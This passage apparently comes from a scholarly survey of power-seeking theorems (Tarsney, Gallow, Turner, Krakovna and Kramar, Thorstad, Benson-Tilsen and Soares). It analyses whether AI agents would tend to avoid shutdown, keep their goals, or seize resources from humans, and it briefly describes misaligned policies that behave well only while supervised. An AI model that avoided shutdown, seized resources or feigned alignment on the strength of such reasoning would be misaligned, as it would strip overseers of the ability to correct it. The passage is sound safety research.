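The permuted definitions cover more cases because they don't depend on *which* outcomes an agent can bring about. For example, one option might let the agent choose between blue and green, while another gives it red. Neither set of lotteries contains the other, but if we swap the labels "red" and "blue", the second set fits inside the first. By symmetry, a random agent is as likely to favour a set of lotteries as its relabelled copy, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it worse. The agent is therefore at least as likely to choose the wider option, and in this example it does so two times in three if there are no ties.

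The wider option isn't always *more* likely to be chosen, though. In Tarsney's counterexample, one option gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to three outcomes. The other lets the agent choose between a lottery of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and a lottery of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second option is wider because exchanging the first two outcomes turns the single lottery into one of the pair. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second takes the single lottery, an agent with the opposite preference takes the pair, and the two preferences are equally likely. Adding the lottery of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 only attracts agents that would have chosen the second option anyway. Permuted interiority avoids this problem because it leaves room for improvement in every direction.

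### Options that no measure of power can rank

All four definitions leave many pairs of options unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking, such as one that gives each position a single number for its power, can be even weakly convergent under the three conditions alone.

The proof needs only one pair of options. Suppose there are four outcomes. With the first option, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. With the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

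An agent that gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the others a utility of 1 can get an expected utility of 1 from the first option, by ruling out the outcome it dislikes, but at most 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6 from the second. An agent that likes exactly one outcome gets only 1/3 from the first option but 1/2 from the second. Nearly all random agents will therefore choose the first option if nearly all have a single dislike, and the second if nearly all have a single favourite. Both distributions can meet all three conditions, provided that every other kind of utility function has a small probability. So whichever option we rank higher, some permitted distribution makes a random agent more likely to choose the other.

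One candidate for a complete measure is the highest probability that the agent could give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all possible sets. In the four-outcome example, both options score 31/48, so they are equally powerful by this measure, although hardly any agent of either kind is indifferent between them.

Tarsney distinguishes between agents that are easy to please and agents that are hard to please. An agent that is easy to please mostly wants protection against a few bad outcomes, so insurance suits it. One that is hard to please mostly wants a better chance of a few excellent outcomes, which makes a long shot more suitable. To predict which kind of power an AI system would prefer, we would need to know something about how its goals arise.

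### Near-absolute power

This problem disappears at the top of the scale, where an agent has *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For every expected-utility maximizer, this position has at least as much expected utility as any other. Nobody is likely to have absolute power in practice, but the value of a position changes gradually as its lotteries change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

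Tarsney concludes that his results will predict the most about AI agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Such agents would usually find that power tempting, unless their prospects without it were already very good or seeking it had very large downsides. The results will predict much less if future agents live in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't control everything, and where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet private life.

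Absolute power in this sense is power-to, not power-over, so several agents can have it at once. In one of Tarsney's examples, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the choice of topping. Tarsney leaves open when one agent's power reduces another's.

He also leaves open how likely a random agent is to seek power when it will probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off. He thinks this question is more useful than the exact odds in easy cases, because even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be worrying.

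### Choosing between single acts

Gallow starts with decisions that the agent makes only once. Each act then gives the agent one fixed lottery instead of a set of lotteries to choose from later. Gallow represents desires by a number for each *world*, a way that everything could turn out, and draws these numbers at random under three assumptions. Every world has the same expected value, a world's value is as likely to be a given distance above that expected value as the same distance below it, and the value of one world is independent of the value of another. Tarsney makes neither of the last two assumptions.

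Under these assumptions, a random agent is just as likely to prefer act *A* to act *B* as the reverse, whatever the two acts are. To see why, write *D*(*W*) for the value of world *W*, and write the difference in expected utility as

EU(*A*) − EU(*B*) = Σ [P<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*) − P<sub>*B*</sub>(*W*)] · *D*(*W*),

where P<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*) is the probability of *W* if the agent performs *A*. Now reflect the agent's desires in the average, so that a world that was three units better than average becomes three units worse. The mirror-image desires are exactly as likely as the original ones, and they reverse the sign of the difference. For every agent that prefers *A*, there is an equally likely one that prefers *B*.

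This result depends on more than ignorance about the agent's goal. Suppose option *A* gives a red prize for certain, and option *B* gives a blue or green prize on a coin toss. Among agents that dislike exactly one prize, two thirds prefer *A*, because the prize they dislike is more likely to be blue or green than red. Among agents that like exactly one prize, two thirds prefer *B*. Gallow gets even odds by assuming that strong likes and strong dislikes are equally common.

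With three or more acts, even odds within each pair no longer mean that every act is equally likely to be the best. For this case, Gallow also assumes that the value of every world comes from the same bell curve, and distinguishes *small-world* from *grand-world* decisions, adapting an idea from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small-world decision, at least one world could result from either of two acts. In a grand-world decision this can't happen, because each world includes which act the agent performed, and the agent may care about that too.

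The distinction affects which acts can be rational. Suppose an agent can bring about any world it likes for certain, or perform one further act that might lead to any of them. In a small-world decision, the uncertain act is never better than all the others, since the agent could pick its favourite world. In a grand-world decision, the uncertain act can be the best, because the agent might enjoy not knowing what will happen. Gallow proves that for any act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many possible desires would make that act the best one.

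There is still a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. When an act spreads its probability over many worlds, an agent's likes and dislikes partly cancel out, so the act's expected utility varies less from one random agent to the next than that of an act with a certain result. The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is proportional to √(Σ P<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*)²), which is 1 for an act that leads to one world for certain and 1/2 for an act that spreads its probability evenly over four worlds. If an agent can choose between one act of the first kind and two of the second, the certain act has about a 40 per cent chance of being the best, and each of the others has about a 30 per cent chance. The certain act is also the most likely to be the worst.

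Gallow also proves that in a grand-world decision with *n* acts, a random agent chooses any given act with a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1). The proof doesn't require the bell curve. The agent chooses an act if it prefers that act to each of the *n* − 1 alternatives, and it prefers the act to any one alternative with a probability of 1/2. Preferring the act to one alternative is a sign that the agent values the act highly, which makes it more likely to prefer the act to the others too, so the probability of choosing the act is at least the product of the halves. That probability also can't exceed 1/2, because the agent must prefer the act to at least one alternative.

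The lower bound applies to harmful acts as well as harmless ones. If one of four acts is an attempt to take over, a random agent chooses it at least 12.5 per cent of the time, which is worrying. But with twenty acts, the minimum falls to about one in half a million.

### Keeping desires and keeping choices open

Most arguments for instrumental convergence are about gaining something now to use later, so decisions with several steps matter more than single-step ones. Gallow considers two kinds of agent. A *resolute* agent chooses a complete plan at the beginning and sticks to it. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will want to do at each later step and chooses its first step accordingly.

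Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day for five days. It must accept one, which ends the game, and the prizes' values to it are drawn from the same bell curve. On the first day, it can take prize *a* or wait. A resolute agent has five plans to choose from, and four of them involve waiting. A sophisticated agent that waits will get the best of the four remaining prizes, and *a* has only a one-in-five chance of being better than that one. Both kinds of agent therefore wait with a probability of 4/5. In general, Gallow finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later.

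Agents also tend to keep their desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or first change its desires in a way that will make it choose *a*. If it cares only about whether it gets *a* or *b*, it has nothing to gain from the change and may lose by it. If it also cares about whether its desires change, it compares one world (changed desires, with *a*) with the better of two worlds (unchanged desires, with *a* or with *b*). When all three values come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better option two times in three.

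In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's result doesn't depend on such a requirement, since it assumes only that the agent ranks the available futures by the desires it has when it chooses.

These biases somewhat resemble Bostrom's convergent goals, but Gallow denies that they amount to power-seeking. More intelligence might make an agent's future choices harder to predict, so an agent that prefers to leave less to chance has some reason not to improve itself. Wiping out humanity might make the world more predictable afterwards, but the outcome of the attempt would depend on how people responded. Other people also present an agent with decisions it wouldn't face alone, so a future without humans might contain fewer choices.

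A bias towards more choices can work against survival. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose that there are at most ten rounds and that a resolute agent is equally likely to choose any plan. Ten of the eleven possible plans start with pulling the trigger. An agent that pulls it ten times has a 16 per cent chance of surviving.

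The biases may also be small in absolute terms. Gallow counts an act as convergent if an agent chooses it from a menu of *n* acts with probability above 1/*n*. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to say either. Thorstad points out that a bias towards open options also falls short of the catastrophic pursuit claim.

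Gallow shows that, for a resolute agent, any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one. Gaining power can still be a likely first step, depending on how many good plans it leads to. If nearly all the available plans begin by acquiring better tools, the best plan probably will too.

### When outcomes include the act

The remaining difference between the two accounts comes from what counts as an outcome in each. In the argument from inclusion, the cabinet example is a small-world decision because getting the red prize counts as the same outcome with or without the key. In the grand-world version, "red with the key" and "red without the key" are different outcomes, and an agent may prefer one to the other.

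Neither paper states how this affects Tarsney's results, but the effect follows from the definitions. In a grand-world decision, every outcome that can follow one act is impossible after any other. The sets of lotteries open to the agent after two different acts therefore never overlap, so neither set can include the other. This means no act gives more power than another in the sense of inclusion. Interiority requires inclusion, so it fails too. The propositions about these two definitions are still true, but they apply to no pairs of acts.

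Whether permuted interiority has any instances depends on how strictly we read "interior". Only some outcomes can follow a given act, so the corresponding lotteries form a flat set in the space of all lotteries, like a sheet of paper in a room. A flat set has no interior in the full space, so on the strict reading permuted interiority has no instances either. An example in Tarsney's appendix uses a looser reading, on which a flat set can have an interior of its own, so some instances remain.

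On the strict reading, only the weak result for permuted inclusion still applies, so a random agent is at least as likely to choose the wider option as the narrower one. The counterexample to a strict result relied on outcomes that both options could lead to. If the options share no outcomes, the narrower option's value can vary while the wider option's value stays fixed. For some goals, the narrower option's value will then fall between the value of the wider option and that of the relabelled copy inside it. Because of these goals, the agent is strictly more likely to choose the wider option.

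The cabinet shows how much changes. Suppose that the values of all the outcomes are independent and come from the same bell curve:

| What happens without the key | Chance of taking the key if only the prize matters | Chance if the act matters too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent gets red | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| The agent gets a random prize | 1 | about 0.81 |

The agent still usually takes the key, in line with the bias Gallow describes towards keeping choices open. But taking the key would now leave some agents worse off, because they would rather have a random prize without the key than their favourite prize with it.

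The argument about survival changes in the same way. It assumed that an agent could survive, do nothing, and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. If outcomes record whether the agent accepted its own shutdown, these are different outcomes. Absolute power also becomes impossible, because an agent that has seized control can no longer bring about a world in which it never did. The probability that a random agent seizes control then depends on how many outcomes each choice leaves available. If seizing control leaves 999 and refraining leaves one, the probability is 99.9 per cent, provided there are no ties. If refraining also leaves 999, it is 50 per cent.

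Gallow thinks grand-world decisions are the right model because the real world is a grand world. An AI whose greatest desire is to calculate digits of π might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to seize resources, and the way we describe its options shouldn't rule that out. Gallow points out that many formal treatments, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, do rule it out in this way.

The weaker part of Gallow's model is the assumption that the values of different worlds are independent. Under this assumption, we can't infer how much an agent would value red without the key from how much it values red with it. Few familiar goals are like this. A system that wanted to find a cancer drug would presumably value the drug about as highly whether it had used its own computers or rented ones. The more an agent cares about results and the less about how it gets them, the closer its behaviour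 comes to the small-world figures in the table. But training might also give a system strong preferences about means, for example against taking resources without permission, and these could outweigh better results.

The strength of the derivation claim therefore changes even under a fixed definition of "goal". If an agent cares only about results, power it can gain without giving anything up is never a disadvantage, and in the case of interiority every random agent will choose it. If the agent's own acts can matter just as much, it is drawn to power only to the extent that power leads to more outcomes worth having than the alternatives do. Someone who defines having a goal as maximizing expected utility over outcomes still has to say whether the agent's own acts count as outcomes, and what reason there is to expect AI systems to care about those acts.

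## Goals as rewards, and decision rules short of optimal

In reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns by trial and error, researchers usually express a goal as a *reward function*. A reward function assigns a number to each state the agent passes through, unlike a utility function over final outcomes. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Most published power-seeking theorems use this definition.

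The standard model is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a fixed probability of reaching each next state that depends only on the current state and action. In the video game Pac-Man, each state is a game screen and each action is a move. A reward *k* steps away counts for γ<sup>*k*</sup> of its full value, where γ is a *discount rate* between 0 and 1. If γ is 1/2, a reward one step away counts for half its value and a reward two steps away for a quarter. A policy is *optimal* for a reward function if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards.

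On this definition, having a goal means following an optimal policy for some reward function. Taken literally, this is too broad, because every policy is optimal for a reward function that gives all states the same reward. The theorems are therefore about what *most* reward functions favour, and their conclusions depend heavily on how one counts reward functions.

### POWER and the theorems about it

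In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by how well an agent could do on average if somebody drew its reward function *R* from a given distribution:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can expect from state *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so the result stays finite as γ approaches 1.

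Turner gives an example in his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. An agent can eat candy now or wait, and if it waits it can eat a chocolate bar or hug a friend. It stays forever in whichever of these three states it picks, and each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent at the candy has no choices left, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that has waited can take the better of two rewards, so its POWER is 2/3.

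An agent's POWER can rise and fall as it acts. Turner imagines a clown who steals millions from organised crime and then burns the money. Stealing the money increased the clown's POWER and burning it reduced it, so it makes no sense to ask whether the clown sought power overall.

The theorems compare the *options* available at different states. Turner and colleagues represent an option by the discounted number of times a policy visits each state. Their first theorem is that if one state's options include a relabelled copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward functions. Tarsney's permuted definitions of power use the same kind of relabelling.

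"Most" has a technical meaning here. For any reward function, or any distribution of them, the rewards can be rearranged among the states in different ways. By the theorem, at least as many of all the possible rearrangements give more POWER to the state with the wider options as give it less.

The second theorem is about behaviour. Suppose one action leads to a part of the environment whose options include a copy of those that another action leads to, and the agent can reach these parts only by taking one of the two actions. Then for most reward functions, in the same sense of "most", the first action is at least as likely to be optimal as the second. Keeping options open therefore tends to be optimal, at any discount rate.

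The second theorem does not follow from the first, because an action can lead to more POWER and still usually be suboptimal. In an example from the paper's appendix, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. The second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because going through the higher-POWER state would usually be a detour.

Both theorems require symmetries that few environments have. Turner and colleagues need less symmetry if the agent cares only about its average reward in the very long run. For any given state, most reward functions then make it optimal not to end up there forever. A robot, for example, may cross a particular spot in a room but tends not to stay there forever. If shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, the agent can't just pass through it, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether.

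### How the count depends on the model

We can calculate the size of this effect in a simple case. Suppose an extremely patient agent can settle permanently in any of *n* + *m* states, and the states' rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, without ties. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best state is in a given group of *n* with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). If one state is shutdown and three are not, the agent avoids shutdown with probability 3/4.

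Turner applies the same arithmetic to a position in noughts and crosses. Five of the available moves end the game at once, and a sixth leaves five possible final positions. If rewards for final positions are random, the sixth move is best half the time, and each of the others is best a tenth of the time.

Thorstad objects that this kind of counting can just as easily imply that an agent will be harmless. He replaces the shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. An agent can move from any of these states to any other, but it can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, its options include a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so Turner and colleagues' own theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. For example, if the agent can settle in twelve states in Dreamland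 and three elsewhere, it enters Dreamland with probability 12/15, or 80 per cent.

Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues have two possible answers, and that both cause problems for their argument. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then engineers could remove the threat by building a Dreamland. Or they could say that an intelligent agent would realise that Dreamland's states are all much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but he argues that if the number of states in Dreamland makes no difference to the agent, we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

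A defender could reply that Dreamland is not just a more detailed description of shutdown. An agent in Dreamland can choose which sheep to count, while an agent that has shut down controls nothing, however many states we use to describe the machine afterwards. The agent in Dreamland does have more options under the definition of POWER, but this shows that the definition gives control over trivial things the same weight as control over factories.

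The defender can also reject the assumption that rewards are independent. If an agent values all twelve dream states equally, they count as a single draw against the other three, and the chance of entering Dreamland falls from 80 to 25 per cent. But a real agent might also value the other three states nearly equally. Predicting what it will do therefore requires a substantial assumption about its goal, namely which differences between states it cares about.

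Turner addresses part of this problem in his post. He doesn't expect rewards to be independent in realistic tasks, but assumes independence to avoid silly cases, such as one where only candy ever has a reward. Later versions of the theorems replace this assumption with the count over rearrangements. But that doesn't answer Thorstad, because if we take a reward function that values all the dream states equally and rearrange its rewards among all the states, most of the resulting functions will no longer value the dream states equally.

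Turner's claim about shutdown is conditional on representing shutdown as a single final state. His treatment of Pac-Man depends on a similar choice. If every death leads to the same "game over" screen, death is one state among thousands. If the final screen shows where everything was when Pac-Man died, there are many death states, although dying on the next move still leads to only one of them. Turner also warns that what an agent can do affects what is useful to it. Driving to an airport helps most people reach a random place on Earth, but it doesn't help someone whose private jet can take off from anywhere.

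### Retargetable decision rules

Outside small games, even very capable systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, therefore set out to show that the tendency to seek power doesn't require optimal choice. Their result covers many ways of turning a goal into a choice, which makes it the closest thing in this literature to a proof that the conclusion is robust, although they don't present it as an answer to disputes about the word "goal".

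Suppose Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him at once, or right, where he can end up with a cherry or an apple. A decision rule takes some *setting* as input, such as a utility function, and gives each outcome a probability. The rule is *retargetable* from death to fruit if a single rearrangement turns every setting that makes death more likely than fruit into one that makes fruit more likely than death.

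For an agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility, swapping death's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's reverses the preference, so the rule is retargetable in two ways. In general, a rule is retargetable in *n* ways if *n* rearrangements reverse the preference, all produce permissible settings, and no two ever produce the same setting.

The theorem then follows by counting. Each setting that favours death corresponds to *n* settings that favour fruit, and no two settings that favour death share any of these. So among all the rearrangements of a setting, those that favour fruit outnumber those that favour death by at least *n* to one. This means at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of all the rearrangements favour fruit or are neutral.

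Besides ordinary optimal choice, Turner and Tadepalli prove this for several rules:

- *Random choice among the best*: the agent picks at random from the options that tie for the highest expected utility.
- *Minimizing*: the agent picks the option with the lowest expected utility.
- *Boltzmann choice*: the agent might pick any option, but the probability rises exponentially with the option's expected utility.
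- *Best of k*: the agent looks at *k* options drawn at random and picks the best of them.
- *Satisficing*: the agent picks at random from all the options that are good enough.
- *Quantilizing*: the agent picks at random from a top fraction of the options, such as the best tenth.

They also prove a general version for any rule whose choices depend only on the options' expected utilities. The following table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives, using their numbers, with utilities of 0, 5 and 10 for the three outcomes in some order.

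| Decision rule | Death has utility 0 | Death has utility 5 | Death has utility 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximizing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimizing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Boltzmann choice | over 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Satisficing (at least 3 is good enough) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Choosing an outcome at random | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the table, more settings favour survival than death under every rule. But agreement between the rules is weak evidence, because it includes even minimizing, which is the reverse of maximizing, and choosing at random, which involves no preferences. All the rules agree because there are two fruits and one ghost, so anything that changes that count, such as a Dreamland, changes the result for all of them together.

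### What retargetability assumes

The theorem for rules based on expected utility requires the larger set of options to contain *n* relabelled copies of the smaller one, and the relabelling to leave the full set of options unchanged. Real environments may be only approximately symmetric in this way. Turner and Tadepalli also don't yet see how to apply their result to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe, which is how many researchers would describe the real world.

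A less obvious assumption is that the agent can bring about whichever outcome it selects, even if it selects at random. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli compare the random chooser to someone who drives to a randomly chosen destination, rather than someone who turns the steering wheel at random. The first driver has to know how to get anywhere on the map.

The theorem also assumes that the system selects among *outcomes*. Turner and Tadepalli show why this matters with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose player starts on a platform with five possible actions. Suppose the player will die unless the first action is to climb down the ladder. If the system ranks final outcomes, most settings lead it to climb down, because a living player can reach far more of them. If it ranks the five actions themselves, then by the same mathematics four fifths of the settings lead it to choose another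 action, and the player dies.

So the result holds for different ways of choosing among outcomes, from strict maximizing to settling for something good enough, but it may not hold for a system that chooses among something other than outcomes. Many disputes about whether an AI system has goals are about whether its behaviour reflects any ranking of outcomes or only habits and rules about what to do next. Turner and Tadepalli list retargetability over actions alone as a case where their results seem less concerning, though they add that such a system would be less useful.

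Researchers have proposed quantilizing as a safer alternative to maximizing, reasoning that an agent that avoids extreme optimization will also avoid extreme behaviour. But if most of the available options involve keeping power, a quantilizer that chooses at random from the best tenth will usually keep power too. In the Pac-Man example, a satisficer whose utility for death is high enough is as likely to die as to survive, while a maximizer that ranks death highest always dies. "Most settings favour survival" can therefore describe agents whose preference for survival differs greatly in strength, and the theorem doesn't measure what they would give up to survive.

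For trained AI systems, the condition concerns the retargetability of the training process, which turns a reward function supplied by developers into a policy. Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods will be more retargetable. DQN, a 2015 algorithm, explored too poorly to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so rewarding it for items elsewhere could not lead it out. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far more of the game, can probably learn to collect whatever items the developers reward. A method that can train a robot to clean a room is more valuable if it can also train the robot to do something else.

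This is a good argument for the coverage claim, and it doesn't require deciding whether the trained system "really" has goals. It supports a claim about reward functions that developers *could* choose. To predict what trained systems will do, we also need to know which reward functions developers are likely to choose and what systems learn from them.

### What training produces

In May 2023, Turner added a note to his own post calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. Turner and Tadepalli explain in another footnote that reward changes a network's parameters during training, which affects how the network will behave in new situations but doesn't ensure that it will try to obtain reward. In his note, Turner credits the paper on retargetability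 with a more realistic treatment, so his criticism applies mainly to the theorems about optimal policies.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume only that an agent learns some goal that fits its training, not necessarily the reward its developers specified. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, developers rewarded an agent in the video game CoinRun for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

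Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in an unfamiliar state, where it can either shut down or continue. In their model, shutting down gives a reward only once, while the agent can collect the rewards of certain other states repeatedly by returning to them. If γ is 0.9 and the agent can visit such a state on the next step and every second step after that, the discounted visits add up to about 5.3.

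If a compatible goal makes shutting down the best choice, shutdown must have a higher reward than each of these repeatable states, or the agent would do better by returning to one of them. If we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a repeatable state, the agent can collect the higher reward many times, so shutting down is no longer best. The new goal is also compatible, because the agent encountered neither state in training. With *n* repeatable states there are *n* such swaps, and Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent avoids shutdown for a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals.

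They state their simplifying assumptions. The agent learns a goal during training, and that goal is chosen at random from the compatible set. The numbers of states and actions are finite, no reward is negative, and the agent gives a great deal of weight to future rewards. The agent also can't get from the new state to any state it encountered in training.

The last assumption makes the swaps possible, but it also means that the agent learned nothing in training about the value of anything it can now reach. In CoinRun, the agent consistently ran to the end of unfamiliar levels because it had learned something general about levels. An agent with a random compatible goal would have no particular reason to do this, so the example casts doubt on the idea that the agent will pick these values at random. It supports the claim that an agent can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards, but suggests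 that the wrong goals it learns are simple and few.

Thorstad raises a similar objection to the original theorems. He imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values would make him prefer robbery, but that is no reason to think he nearly became a robber. If he adds blackmail and murder as options, with even lower values, three quarters of the rearrangements favour a crime, the same fraction that favours avoiding shutdown in the four-state example. Yet he is no more likely to have grown up a criminal. Similarly, he argues, an intelligent agent that learns values from reasonably good training data isn't merely lucky if it prefers shutting down to harming people.

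Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that their definition of "most" gives every rearrangement equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice, and that developers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answer that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage dangerous power-seeking. That is plausible, but the difficulty depends on how developers work, which the theorems don't address. Tarsney makes the related point that the more a theorem assumes about an agent's goals or environment, the less it supports a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

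A stronger reply is that training favours dangerous goals, however few of the possible goals are dangerous. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a policy with far-reaching misaligned goals would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise misbehaviour. It would therefore earn high rewards in training, which would reinforce those goals. But an agent that wanted to do what its supervisors intended would also earn high rewards, so the argument needs a further reason to expect that the misaligned goals would come first or earn more. It also assumes that the policy already has such goals and understands its own situation, which a theorem about rewards cannot establish.

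### Regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model doesn't depend on counting reward functions, so Dreamland isn't an objection to it. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes the model's universe as a set of separate regions. At each step, an agent decides what to do in each region and how many resources to use there. The agent assigns a utility to the state of every region and maximizes the sum over all regions and steps.

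The theorems concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a *cheap lunch*, a way of acting in a region that always returns the resources invested and sometimes yields more. If an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there. If the extra resources would also raise its utility elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region, though perhaps in a better way than the cheap lunch. The same is true of a region the agent does care about, provided that it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

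Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which every region contains the same number of bits. Each bit is 1, 0 or permanently disordered. The agent gains one unit of energy by turning a 1 into a disordered bit, and can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but values them more in some regions than others. Suppose a 1 is worth three points per step in one region and one point in the region where humans live. The agent gains two points per step by destroying a 1 in the human region and using the energy to create one in the other. It will continue until it runs out of bits to trade.

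Benson-Tilsen and Soares have proved a version of the pursuit claim for agents like these, since their theorem describes what every optimal strategy does. But their model assumes a need for resources. Turner considers that a big assumption, because it is unclear what counts as a resource and why an AI's utility function should depend on resources. The model also cannot represent an agent that objects to the act of *taking* things from people, separately from caring about the condition in which it leaves them.

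Thorstad finds the theorems about indifference plausible but unsurprising, since he doesn't care about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. But the argument for AI risk is supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including some that care about people. The theorems show that those agents will sometimes move resources from one region to another, as any government does, but not that they will take enough to disempower humanity permanently.

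How much they take depends on the weight of the human region, and Thorstad points out that this weight is given in the model. If designers set it, we might expect them to choose a high one, and then, by the same theorems, resources will flow *towards* humans. Designers could also limit how much utility an agent can get from any region, make it averse to risk, or have it rule out acts that people would probably judge catastrophic. Thorstad sees a tension in assuming that an agent is clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple for any of these measures.

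A high weight would not be enough to protect people, though. Benson-Tilsen and Soares observe that their agent never leaves the human region alone. It destroys all the bits there for energy if the weight is low, and sets many of them to 1 and destroys the rest if the weight is high. Either way, the region ends up as the agent prefers, and people may want something more complicated than a long row of 1s. Thorstad answers that the theorems don't show that an AI's preferences would differ from ours in this way. He is right, but his proposal to give the human region a high weight depends on the agent valuing the right things in it.

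### From avoiding shutdown to catastrophe

The theorems about rewards predict at most that agents will keep their options open and avoid shutdown. Thorstad argues that this is no reason to believe AI systems would try to disempower humanity, which is the step in the argument for AI risk that needs support. It supports a different step, by answering a sceptic who accepts that the systems would try but replies that people could switch them off.

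Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment. But they describe this as an extrapolation from their results, and say they don't yet formally understand when or why agents that seek POWER would disempower others. An agent with high POWER is in a good position to achieve many different goals, and Thorstad notes that it might use that position to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

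Someone could bridge the gap by arguing that an agent must control people to be sure they will never switch it off. Whether an agent would try this depends on what else it values and how likely the attempt is to fail. Gallow's doubts apply here too, since a world without people might offer an agent fewer choices.

Thorstad's objection has less force against a more modest use of the theorems. Even if a system has no plan to take over, being able to switch it off lets people correct mistakes they missed in training. If trained agents tended to resist shutdown, as Krakovna and Kramar conclude under their assumptions, ordinary mistakes would be harder to undo. Whether this would lead to the permanent disempowerment of humanity would still depend on how much harm a system could do before people found another way to stop it.

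## Goals that are not rankings of outcomes

Power-seeking theorems assume that a system ranks outcomes, or states of the world, and chooses accordingly. Many ordinary goals don't fit this description. Someone can want to keep a promise, have no preference between two careers, or want lunch today without caring about next year. Anyone who claims power-seeking follows under every reasonable definition of "goal" has to derive it for goals like these or show that very capable systems won't have them.

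Defenders often try to rule such goals out with *coherence arguments*, which are meant to show that an agent without a consistent ranking of outcomes will end up worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. If a trader offers these swaps in turn, the agent ends up with an apple again but three pennies poorer, and the trader can start over. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

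John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent chooses as though it maximized the expected value of some utility function exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one the agent prefers.
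- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

According to coherence arguments, an agent that breaks these conditions will sometimes follow a *dominated* strategy, meaning that some other strategy would never do worse and would certainly do better in at least one situation. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes the last step of the argument. People shouldn't expect to notice such failures in a system much smarter than they are, because the system would notice them too, so it should look to them like an expected-utility maximizer.

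### Preferences over whole histories

Shah accepts that conclusion but argues that it excludes no behaviour at all. Take any policy, and define a utility function over actions and the histories that lead up to them:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Following the policy then earns the highest possible total. (If some actions can end the run early, the function must also give 0 for everything after the first departure from the policy. Otherwise the agent might depart once in order to last longer and collect more.)

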